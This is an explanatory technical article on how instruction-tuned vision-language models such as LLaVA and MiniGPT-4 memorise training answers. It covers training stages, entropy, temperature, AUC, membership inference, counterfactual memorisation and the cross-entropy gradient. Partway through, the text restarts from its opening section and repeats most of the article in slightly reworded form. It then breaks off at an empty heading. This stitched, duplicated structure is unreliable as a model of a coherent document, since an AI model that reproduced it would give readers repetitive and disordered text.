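# Training-data memorisation in instruction-tuned multimodal models

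## How these models are trained and what memorisation means

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates text. Developers teach it to respond to requests through instruction tuning, a later stage of training on triples of an image, a question and one written answer. The model learns general skills from these triples, such as naming objects or reading signs. It may also retain information about individual triples, which is usually called memorisation. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a private photograph or a licensed dataset was used to train a model.

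A reference answer is the one written answer paired with an image and question in the training data. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the open vision-language model LLaVA, includes an example from the model's training data. A photograph shows people loading suitcases into a black SUV in an underground car park. Its captions include "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV" and "Luggage surrounds a vehicle in an underground parking area". A longer description begins "The image is an underground parking area with a black sport utility vehicle". All three are correct, but only the longer description was used as a training answer, so it is the reference answer.

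Training raises the probability of the wording used in the training data, even when nothing in the image makes it better than other correct wordings. The model may end up with a response preference, meaning extra probability for one wording over other correct wordings for a given image and question. Why this happens, and whether it can be detected from outside the model, depends a good deal on exposure. An exposure is one occasion on which a training item contributes to an update of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The effect is clear after many passes over a small dataset, but close to undetectable for a single image seen once in a large dataset.

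GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the reference answer from the captions and a list of object positions, without access to the photograph. It wrote the other answers in LLaVA's instruction data in much the same way (ChatGPT helped in early trials), so a model trained on them will probably start many descriptions with "The image is" or "The image features", including descriptions of photographs it never trained on. A tendency to use that opening therefore reflects the general style of the data, and only a tendency to produce the particular sentences about this car park would be a trace of this item.

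### The three parts

LLaVA consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing a patch of the image. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. The projector then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. It does this with a single matrix W, computing H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is a sequence of visual tokens. A token is ordinarily a word or a piece of a word, and a visual token is a vector that represents a piece of the picture and has the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model, an open chat model called Vicuna, receives the visual tokens along with the tokens of the question and writes the answer one token at a time.

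MiniGPT-4 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has nearly the same design. It also uses Vicuna and a single linear layer as the projector, but adds another ready-made module, a Q-Former, between the encoder and projector to condense the encoder's output.

Training can store information only in parameters that are free to change, so the division into parts matters for memorisation. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, compared models whose first training stage changed only the projector with models whose first stage also changed the language model. The second group scored 5.5 percentage points higher at telling apart similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and did no worse on general questions. This result concerns knowledge of categories, so it is only indirect evidence about memorisation of single items.

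### What each stage trains

LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, keeping the encoder and language model fixed, on 595,000 image-caption pairs from the web. Each pair becomes a request for a brief description of the image, with the original caption as the target response. This stage lasts one epoch, or one full pass over the training set, so the model is exposed to each unduplicated pair once.

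The second stage is instruction tuning, which updates both the projector and the language model but keeps the encoder fixed. The 158,000 samples consist of 58,000 conversations about a picture, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that need some reasoning, such as what difficulties the people in the car park face. Liu and colleagues trained on them for three epochs. The loss, which training minimises, counts only the tokens of the answer and the mark that ends it. The image and the question serve as context, and the model isn't trained to predict them.

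In three epochs, the model sees each triple three times, but it can see an image more often because several triples can share one. The paper uses the car-park photograph to illustrate all three types of answer. If all three answers were in the training set, the model would see the photograph nine times and each answer three times.

MiniGPT-4 is trained more lightly. Its first stage covers about five million image-text pairs. For the second, Zhu and colleagues had the model from the first stage describe 5,000 images, used ChatGPT to correct the descriptions, checked them by hand and kept about 3,500. They then tuned the model on these for 400 steps of 12 samples each, or 4,800 exposures, which is about 1.4 passes through the data. This took seven minutes on one processor. Both stages trained only the projector. The few passes and small trainable part make heavy memorisation less likely than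 the tiny second-stage dataset might suggest.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, retrained LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and found LLaVA's training items easier to recognise. They attributed this mainly to LLaVA's trainable language model. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate this cause, because LLaVA is also normally trained with more passes over its data and on a different kind of text.

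LLaVA-1.5, the version most later studies build on, keeps the two stages but enlarges the projector to two layers (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). It uses 558,000 pairs in the first stage and 665,000 instruction samples in the second. Much of the added material comes from academic question sets whose answers are a single word, a phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A one-word answer leaves hardly any room for a preference between wordings, so far fewer than 665,000 of the samples give the model a chance to memorise a wording.

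### Older models and current ones

All of these are old models by now. Researchers keep using them because studying memorisation requires knowing what was in the training set, and for most strong models nobody outside the company knows. Even LLaVA is only partly open, since OpenAI never disclosed the images used to train CLIP. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building a LLaVA-style model with a different encoder, one trained on a public set of about 2.32 billion image-text pairs. They then trained the model on the two LLaVA-1.5 datasets, of 558,000 and 665,000 items, so researchers can check every image used at every stage of training.

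Current open models follow the same outline in different proportions. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual recipe: developers obtain a vision encoder, align the connector with the language model, tune all the parts on instructions, and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces. Qwen3-VL is a prominent example. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its developers trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion. They next trained it for two epochs on about 1.2 million instruction samples, a third of them pure text, then on the outputs of a stronger model and with reinforcement learning.

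*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a successor to LLaVA with public training data. Training starts with the familiar 558,000 pairs, continues with 85 million captioned images, and ends with instruction tuning on a new set of 22 million samples plus a further public collection. All parameters are trainable after the first stage. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) lists one epoch of instruction tuning for both the 4-billion-parameter version of this model and LLaVA-1.5.

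| Model | Year | Instruction samples | Epochs of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 2023 | about 3,500 | about 1.4 |
| LLaVA | 2023 | 158,000 | 3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 665,000 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 2025 | 22 million, plus a further public set | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | about 1.2 million | 2 |

Some recent designs depart further from LLaVA. The model described in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence, and its language model accesses them through separate layers. Its developers removed duplicates from their 7.6 million instruction samples and used no reinforcement learning. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) survey the wider move towards training image and text together in one network, and treat LLaVA-type models mainly as a baseline.

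The old data are still in use, though. *LoopVL* (2026) reports a fine-tuning mixture of 16.81 billion tokens, of which 0.55 billion, or about 3 per cent, come from LLaVA-1.5's instruction set. The mixture may well include GPT-4's sentences about the luggage.

Measurements made on LLaVA cannot be assumed to hold for these systems. More trainable parameters give a model more room to store an item, which tends to increase memorisation. In a larger dataset, each item accounts for a smaller share of the updates, and later training on other material may overwrite what the model stored, so both of these changes tend to reduce it. The training recipes alone do not show which effect is larger. The number of passes over the data has stayed low and fairly constant, at between one and three.

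### Distributions, entropy, temperature and AUC

For a given image and question, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a conditional distribution over answers because the probabilities depend on the image and the question. In an example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper, the model is asked what colour shirt a man is wearing and answers with a full sentence. When the question also asks for a single word or phrase, the model gives the same fact about the same picture as "Yellow."

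The model builds the probability of an answer token by token:

P(answer | image, question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one token given the image, the question and the answer so far. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003, so a long answer can have a very low probability even when each of its tokens is likely. The three descriptions of the car park differ in length, so their raw probabilities would be a poor measure of preference.

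Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the options. Suppose a correct answer about the car park can begin only with "The", "A" or "It". If each has a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If "The" has 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, it is 0.57 bits. The second distribution has lower entropy because it is peaked, meaning that most of the probability is on a few options. A peak does not have to come from memorisation, since any competent model will put nearly all the probability on "yes" when asked whether there is a vehicle in the picture.

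Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution when the model writes. The model first computes a score z for each possible next token. The temperature T divides every score before the conversion to probabilities:

P(token j) = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

At T = 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. At T = 2 they become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and at T = 0.5 the first rises to 0.99. An even split stays even at any temperature. Changing the temperature therefore alters a peaked distribution more than a flat one, and Hu and colleagues built several of their tests on that difference.

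AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, here members (items in the training set under study) and non-members (items not in it). It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two members score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.4, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

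Hu and colleagues trained a LLaVA model and scored 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members by how close the model's reply came in meaning to the reference answer. The AUC was 0.5673, so a randomly chosen member scored higher than a randomly chosen non-member about 57% of the time. That is a real difference across a thousand items, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether a particular item was in the training data.

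### Four meanings of memorisation

Researchers use the word for several different things, and a good part of the apparent disagreement about whether these models memorise comes from that.

Memorisation in the everyday sense means verbatim reproduction. Given the image and the question, the model writes out the reference answer, or a long run of it, word for word. This is easy to check by comparing the two texts, but the result depends on how the software chooses each token. For example, a model might give each token of a hundred-token reference answer a probability of 0.9. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model reproduces the whole answer every time, but if the software samples at temperature 1, the same model almost never reproduces the answer exactly.

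Detectable membership is a much weaker criterion. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training set. An item counts as memorised in this sense if such a test can identify it. The model need not repeat anything, since a slight tendency towards the reference wording is enough if the test can detect it. Hu and colleagues use the word in roughly this way when they take their AUC of 0.5673 as a sign of some memorisation. The problem with this definition is that it depends on the quality of the test, which may miss memorised items because it is too weak or may succeed by detecting some other difference between training and non-training items.

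Counterfactual memorisation is the gap in performance on an item between models trained with it and models trained without it:

memorisation of x = average performance on x (trained with x) − average performance on x (trained without x)

If the models trained with the car-park triple give its reference answer an average probability of 0.62 per token, and the models trained without it give 0.60, the gap is 0.02. The 0.60 comes from general skill and house style alone. I consider this subtraction the cleanest of the four ideas, but it takes a lot of compute because it requires training several models.

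## How these models are trained and what memorisation means

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Developers teach it to respond to requests in a later stage of training called instruction tuning, which uses triples of an image, a question and one written answer. The model learns general skills from these triples, such as naming objects or reading signs. It may also retain something of the individual triples, which is usually called memorisation. Memorisation matters to anyone who wants to know whether a private photograph or a licensed dataset was used to train a model.

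*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the open vision-language model LLaVA, includes an example from the model's training data. The photograph shows people loading suitcases into a black SUV in an underground car park. One caption reads "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV", and another reads "Luggage surrounds a vehicle in an underground parking area". A longer description opens with "The image is an underground parking area with a black sport utility vehicle". All three are correct, but only the longer description served as a training answer. It is the reference answer, meaning the one written answer paired with an image and question in the training data.

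Training raises the probability of the wording used in the training data, even when other wordings describe the photograph equally well. The model may then develop a response preference, meaning extra probability for one wording over other correct wordings, for a given image and question. How strong the preference is, and whether anyone can detect it from outside the model, depends a good deal on exposure. An exposure is one use of a training item to update the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The effect is clear after many passes over a small dataset, but close to undetectable for a single image used once in a large dataset.

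GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the reference answer without access to the photograph, using only the captions and a list of object positions. The other answers in LLaVA's instruction data were produced in much the same way, so a model trained on them will probably start many descriptions with "The image is" or "The image features", including descriptions of photographs outside its training set. A preference for these openings therefore reflects the general style of the data, and only a preference for the particular sentences about this car park would be evidence that the model memorised this item.

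### The three parts

LLaVA consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing a patch of the image. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. The projector is a single matrix W that converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. It computes H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is a sequence of visual tokens. A token is ordinarily a word or a piece of a word, which the language model represents as a vector. A visual token is a vector of the same length that represents a piece of the picture. The language model, an open chat model called Vicuna, receives the visual tokens along with the tokens of the question and writes the answer one token at a time.

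MiniGPT-4 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has nearly the same build. It also uses Vicuna and a projector with a single linear layer. It adds another ready-made module, a Q-Former, between the encoder and the projector to condense the encoder's output.

The division into parts matters for memorisation because training can store information only in the parameters it is allowed to change. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) compares models whose first training stage changed only the projector with models whose first stage also changed the language model. The second group scored 5.5 percentage points higher at telling apart similar categories, such as breeds of pet, and no worse on general questions. This result concerns knowledge of categories, so it is only indirect evidence about memorisation of single items.

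### What each stage trains

LLaVA is trained in two stages. In the first, only the projector is trained, while the encoder and the language model stay fixed. The data are 595,000 image-caption pairs from the web. Each image is paired with a request for a brief description, and the target is the original caption. This stage lasts one epoch, which is one full pass over the training set, so the model is trained on each unduplicated item once.

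The second stage is instruction tuning itself, which updates the language model as well as the projector while the encoder stays fixed. The 158,000 samples comprise 58,000 conversations about a picture, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that need some reasoning, such as what difficulties the people in the car park face. Liu and colleagues trained on them for three epochs. The loss, which training minimises, is calculated only on the tokens of the answer and the mark that ends it. The model therefore uses the image and the question as context but isn't trained to predict them.

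Over three epochs, the model trains on each triple three times, but it can train on an image many more times if several triples share that image. For example, the paper uses the car-park photograph to illustrate all three types of answer. If all three answers were in the training set, the model would train on the photograph nine times and on each answer three times.

MiniGPT-4 was trained more lightly, in two stages. The first used about five million image-text pairs. For the second, Zhu and colleagues had the model from the first stage describe 5,000 images, used ChatGPT to correct the descriptions, checked them by hand and kept about 3,500. Tuning on these took 400 steps of 12 samples each, or 4,800 exposures, which is about 1.4 passes through the data. It took seven minutes on one processor. Both stages trained only the projector. The few passes and small trainable part may make heavy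 memorisation less likely, even though the second-stage dataset is tiny.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, trained versions of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and found LLaVA's training items easier to recognise. They attribute this mainly to LLaVA's trainable language model. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that factor, because LLaVA's standard recipe also makes more passes over a different kind of text.

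LLaVA-1.5, which many later studies build on, keeps the two stages. The version in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) expands the projector to two layers and uses 558,000 pairs in the first stage and 665,000 instruction samples in the second. Much of the added material comes from academic question sets whose answers are a single word, a phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A one-word answer leaves hardly any room for a preference between wordings, so the 665,000 samples give the model far fewer than 665,000 chances to memorise such a preference.

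### Older models and current ones

These models are all old now, but researchers keep using them because studying memorisation requires knowing what was in the training set, and for most strong models nobody outside the company knows. Even LLaVA is only partly open, because OpenAI never disclosed the images used to train CLIP, its image encoder. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building a LLaVA-style model with a different encoder, trained on a public set of about 2.32 billion image-text pairs. They then used the 558,000 and 665,000 items of LLaVA-1.5, so anyone can check which images went into each stage of the model's training.

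Current open models follow the same outline in different proportions. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual recipe: obtain a vision encoder, align the connector with the language model, tune all the parts on instructions, and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Qwen3-VL, a prominent example, trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion. They then tuned the model for two epochs on about 1.2 million instruction samples, a third of them pure text. After that, they trained it on the outputs of a stronger model and applied reinforcement learning.

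*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a successor to LLaVA with public training data. Training starts with the 558,000 image-text pairs used for LLaVA-1.5, continues with 85 million captioned images, and ends with instruction tuning on a new set of 22 million samples and a further public collection. All parameters are trainable after the first stage. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) lists one epoch of instruction tuning for both the 4-billion-parameter version of this model and LLaVA-1.5.

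| Model | Year | Instruction samples | Epochs of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 2023 | about 3,500 | about 1.4 |
| LLaVA | 2023 | 158,000 | 3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 665,000 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 2025 | 22 million, plus a further public set | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | about 1.2 million | 2 |

Some recent designs depart further from LLaVA. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence and gives the language model access to them through separate layers. Its developers removed duplicates from their 7.6 million instruction samples and used no reinforcement learning. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider move towards training on images and text together in one network, and uses LLaVA-type models mainly as a baseline.

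The older data are still in use. *LoopVL* (2026) reports a fine-tuning mixture of 16.81 billion tokens, of which 0.55 billion, or about 3 per cent, come from LLaVA-1.5's instruction set. The mixture may well include GPT-4's sentences about the luggage.

A memorisation measurement from LLaVA cannot be assumed to apply to these systems. More trainable parameters give a model more room to store an item, which tends to increase memorisation. A larger dataset tends to reduce it because each item accounts for a smaller share of the updates, and later training on other material may overwrite what the model stored. The training recipes alone do not show which effect is larger. The number of passes over the data has stayed low throughout, between one and three.

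### Distributions, entropy, temperature and AUC

Given an image and a question, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a conditional distribution over answers because the probabilities depend on the image and the question. In an example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper by Liu and colleagues, the question is what colour shirt a man is wearing, and the model answers with a full sentence. When the question also asks for a single word or phrase, the model answers "Yellow," although the image and the colour of the shirt are the same.

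The model builds the probability of an answer token by token:

P(answer | image, question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one token given the image, the question and the answer so far. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities even when every token is the model's most likely choice. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. The three descriptions of the car park differ in length, so their raw probabilities would be a poor measure of preference.

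Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the options. Suppose a correct answer about the car park can begin only with "The", "A" or "It". If each has a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If "The" has 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.57 bits and the distribution is peaked, meaning that most of the probability is on few options. A distribution can be peaked without memorisation. For example, any competent model asked whether there is a vehicle in the picture will put nearly all the probability on "yes".

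Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution when the model writes. The model first computes a score z for each possible next token. The temperature T divides every score before the conversion to probabilities:

P(token j) = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

At T = 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. At T = 2 they become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and at T = 0.5 the first rises to 0.99. An even split stays even at any temperature. Changing the temperature therefore alters a peaked distribution more than a flat one, and Hu and colleagues built membership tests on that difference.

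AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, here members (items in the training set under study) and non-members (items not in it). It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two members score 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.4, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

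Hu and colleagues trained a LLaVA model and scored 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members by how close the model's reply came in meaning to the reference answer. The AUC was 0.5673, so a randomly chosen member scored higher than a randomly chosen non-member about 57 times in 100. That difference is visible across a thousand items but nearly useless for deciding whether a single item is a member.

### Four meanings of memorisation

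Researchers use "memorisation" to mean several different things, so two studies can reach different conclusions about whether a model memorises just because they define the term differently.

In everyday use, memorisation means verbatim reproduction. Given the image and the question, the model writes out the reference answer, or a long run of it, word for word. Checking this only requires comparing two texts, but the result depends on how the software chooses each token. Suppose the model gives each token of a hundred-token reference answer a probability of 0.9. The same model will reproduce the whole answer every time if the software always takes the most probable token, but almost never if it samples at temperature 1.

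Detectable membership is a much weaker standard for memorisation. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training set, and an item counts as memorised in this sense if such a test can identify it. The model need not repeat any of the item. A slight bias towards the reference wording is enough if the test can detect it. Hu and colleagues use the term in roughly this way when they take their AUC of 0.5673 as a sign of some memorisation. This definition is awkward because it depends on the quality of the test, which may fail because it is weak or succeed because it picked up some other difference between items inside and outside the training set.

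Counterfactual memorisation is the gap in performance on an item between models trained with it and models trained without it:

memorisation of x = average performance on x when trained with x − average performance on x when trained without x

If models trained with the car-park triple give its reference answer an average probability of 0.62 per token, and models trained without it give 0.60, the gap is 0.02. General skill and house style account for the 0.60. Subtracting them makes this the cleanest of the four ideas, but it is also the most expensive because it requires training extra models. It can also miss memorisation when a near-copy of the item stays in the training set, because removing the item then changes little even if the model has memorised the text.

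The choice of performance measure also matters. Liu and colleagues randomly dropped up to three quarters of LLaVA-1.5's training mixture without a significant loss on benchmarks, which suggests that most single items contribute almost nothing to general performance. The result doesn't establish whether dropping an item changes how the model words its answer to that item.

A model can recall a fact from training without repeating any of the original wording. Suppose a training answer names the café in a photograph and adds that it opened in 1987, a date that the picture doesn't show. Someone later asks how long the café has been in business, and the model replies that it goes back to the late eighties. The reply shares no phrase with the reference answer, but the information must have come from training, either from this triple or from some other text about the café. The same check wouldn't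 reveal memorisation in the case of the black SUV, because the colour is visible in the image.

The yellow shirt shows that the definitions can give very different results for the same example. Suppose the photograph was a training item, with the request for a single word and the reference answer "Yellow". If the model answers "Yellow", it has reproduced the reference answer verbatim, but a model trained without the photograph would give the same answer. The counterfactual gap is therefore about zero, a membership test has no signal to detect, and the answer reveals no hidden fact. The café example is nearly the reverse, with no reproduction but possibly a large counterfactual gap. A preference for one description of the car park can vary in strength. It can widen the gap and become detectable by a membership test long before it is strong enough for the model to write the description out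 in full.

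## How training on one answer concentrates probability

A preference for one description of the car park begins with the training loss. Instruction tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer. For an answer of n tokens, Hu and colleagues write it as

L = −Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | image, question, tokens before i)

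With natural logarithms, a reference token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.25 adds 1.39, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. At each position, the model has the reference answer's earlier tokens as context, even if it would have written different ones. Each position is therefore a separate prediction in which only the reference token counts as correct.

### The gradient on the scores

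The model computes a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the formula from the last section (with temperature 1) turns the scores into probabilities p. If t is the target, meaning the token that comes next in the reference answer, its loss is

−log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The gradient is the rate at which this loss changes with each score. The term −zₜ contributes −1 for the target and nothing for any other token. The logarithm of the sum contributes exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) for token j, which is just pⱼ. Together they give

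∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1 for the target

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ for every other token

Training moves each score against its gradient. The target's score rises in proportion to 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability, every other score falls in proportion to its own probability, and the changes add up to zero. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The third token is the target. At step size 1, its score rises by 0.8, and the others fall by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

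The gradient does not depend on meaning, so training lowers the score of a synonym with probability 0.3 exactly as much as the score of a mistake with probability 0.3. In practice, the scores of good alternatives fall further than those of bad ones, because a competent model already gives good alternatives more probability. Li and colleagues use the sentence "I like coffee", where training on "coffee" lowers the score of "tea", which is also a sensible ending. In the car-park description, the reference answer begins "The image is an underground parking area", so training lowers the score of "shows" after "The image" far more than the score of "elephant".

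### Four equally good wordings

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of "is", "shows", "depicts" and "features" after "The image". All four can lead to a correct description, but the reference answer uses "is". Suppose also that each update changes the four scores directly, with step size 1. The first update raises the score of "is" by 0.75 and lowers the others by 0.25, which brings the probability of "is" to e / (e + 3) ≈ 0.475.

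| Updates on "is" | Probability of "is" | Probability of each other wording | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.118 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.745 | 0.085 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 0.065 | 0.71 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The gains shrink as "is" becomes more likely, because the update is proportional to one minus the word's probability, but they never reach zero. The loss keeps falling until the reference wording has all the probability, so the concentration stops only when training ends or something counteracts it.

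Probability concentrates on one wording because this loss is combined with a single answer. If the four wordings are targets equally often, the average gradient on each score at the even split is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Individual updates still shift the probabilities, and one round of single updates in the order "is", "shows", "depicts", "features" leaves the last wording at 0.33 and the first at 0.19. Even so, training on several correct answers for the same image should produce a much weaker preference than repeating one answer.

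The example is much simpler than a real model. A real model computes its scores for this sentence from parameters that it uses for every image and answer. Each update changes those parameters rather than the scores directly, so training on other items also changes the scores. Many of LLaVA's answers probably begin "The image features", so training on them raises the score of "features" here too and may undo part of the preference for "is" between exposures. Regularisation, which discourages extreme fits, can also limit how far the scores spread apart. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The step size of 1 on the scores was chosen for convenience, so the four updates in the table do not correspond to four epochs of LLaVA's training.

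### From one token to a whole description

The probability of a description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a description has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.90, its probability is about 0.005, so a model sampling at temperature 1 would write it about once in 194 attempts. Raising each token's probability by a tenth, to 0.99, raises the description's probability to about 0.61, which is 117 times as high.

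Token probabilities are less even in real descriptions, where most tokens are nearly forced by grammar or by the tokens before them, and only a few are choices between wordings. If a description has 45 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each and five choices at 0.5, its total probability is about 0.03. If training raises only the five choices to 0.9, the total rises to about 0.56. A fairly modest preference at a handful of positions can therefore determine whether the model usually reproduces a description or hardly ever does.

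A yes-or-no test of reproduction throws away a lot of information. The usual test for text models gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, returns the rest. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, instead measure extraction as a probability. They multiply the token probabilities of the true continuation, assuming that the software samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and count the passage as extractable if the product is at least 0.001. In one of their examples, the language model Llama 1 13B is given the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation has a probability of 0.1431, so the model produces it about once in seven attempts. Greedy decoding gives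 a slightly different text, so the usual test would record no extraction.

The measurement takes little compute because a single pass through the model gives every token probability. It needs little change for vision-language models, where the image and question replace the opening passage, but the threshold carries over less well. For 50 tokens, a threshold of 0.001 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.87 per token, so the description at 0.90 per token would already count as extractable. A competent model can predict a good part of a plain description from the image, so a high probability is good evidence of memorisation only after the counterfactual comparison.

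Near-copies of a passage add to the risk. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact continuation and two near-copies have a combined probability of 0.358. Adding up the probabilities of all near-copies is impractical, since a 50-token text has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage when the risk is close to the threshold. Cooper and colleagues search only the most probable continuations, which gives a guaranteed lower bound with about as much computation as 20 attempts. In tests of the language model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. Near-copies probably matter at least as much for image descriptions, where "SUV" can replace "sport utility vehicle" without changing the meaning.

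### How an update reaches other answers

Shared parameters mean that training on one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that were never targets. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one small update into three factors:

change in log probability ≈ −η · A · K · G

Here η is the step size and G is the gradient on the scores derived above, which sets the direction of the update. K measures how much the parameter changes that alter the training item's scores also alter the observed item's scores. It is large when both sets of scores depend on the same parameters in similar ways. A converts the change in scores into a change in log probabilities. The paper illustrates this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the two shapes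 look alike, but hardly affects digits that look different.

The analysis assumes that K keeps roughly the same ranking of similar and dissimilar items during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly in the digit network, where the ranking was messy for roughly the first 30 epochs and more stable afterwards. For language models, they could check it only indirectly, using a lower bound for K. The formula therefore predicts the direction of an effect well but its exact size poorly.

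Their experiments on supervised tuning come close to a direct test of response preference. They trained text-only models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions with one preferred answer each. After every 25 updates, they measured the log probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of these questions. The log probability of the reference answers rose throughout. That of rephrased versions written by ChatGPT rose slightly at first and then fell, although many of them kept the meaning. This happens because each update makes similar answers a little more likely, but the reference answer takes a growing share of the probability. As the reference answer becomes more likely, G shrinks, and so does the indirect boost to the rephrasings. The log probability of scrambled versions of the reference answer, which share its words but hardly resemble normal English, fell from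 the start.

In the results that Ren and Sutherland describe in most detail, the average log probability of the reference answers rose from about −130 to −90. That multiplies a typical answer's probability by more than 10¹⁷ but leaves it near 10⁻³⁹, so sampling would essentially never return the answer word for word, even though the model's preference for it was easy to measure. The small training set and several epochs also made this preference easier to detect, so the experiment provides little evidence about an answer that a model trains on once among hundreds of thousands.

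Two other results make it harder to attribute a high probability to training on one item. Preferred answers to other training questions also became more likely as answers to the question under test, though more slowly than its own reference answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of hallucination, where a model answers one question with material from another. A vision-language model could similarly reuse a phrase from a training answer about one car park when it describes another. Ren and Sutherland also found that training on one ChatGPT-written answer raised the probability of others, however different their meanings, and suggest that such answers share a distinctive style. That would help explain how LLaVA picks up the style of the GPT-4 answers it is trained on.

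Repeating the measurements with questions from outside the training set helps to separate these influences. The gap between training and test questions was largest for the reference answers, smaller for answers borrowed from other training questions, and smaller still for the rephrasings. The formula predicts this order, but the paper bases the ranking on visual inspection of the curves and gives no statistical test.

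### How an update reaches other images

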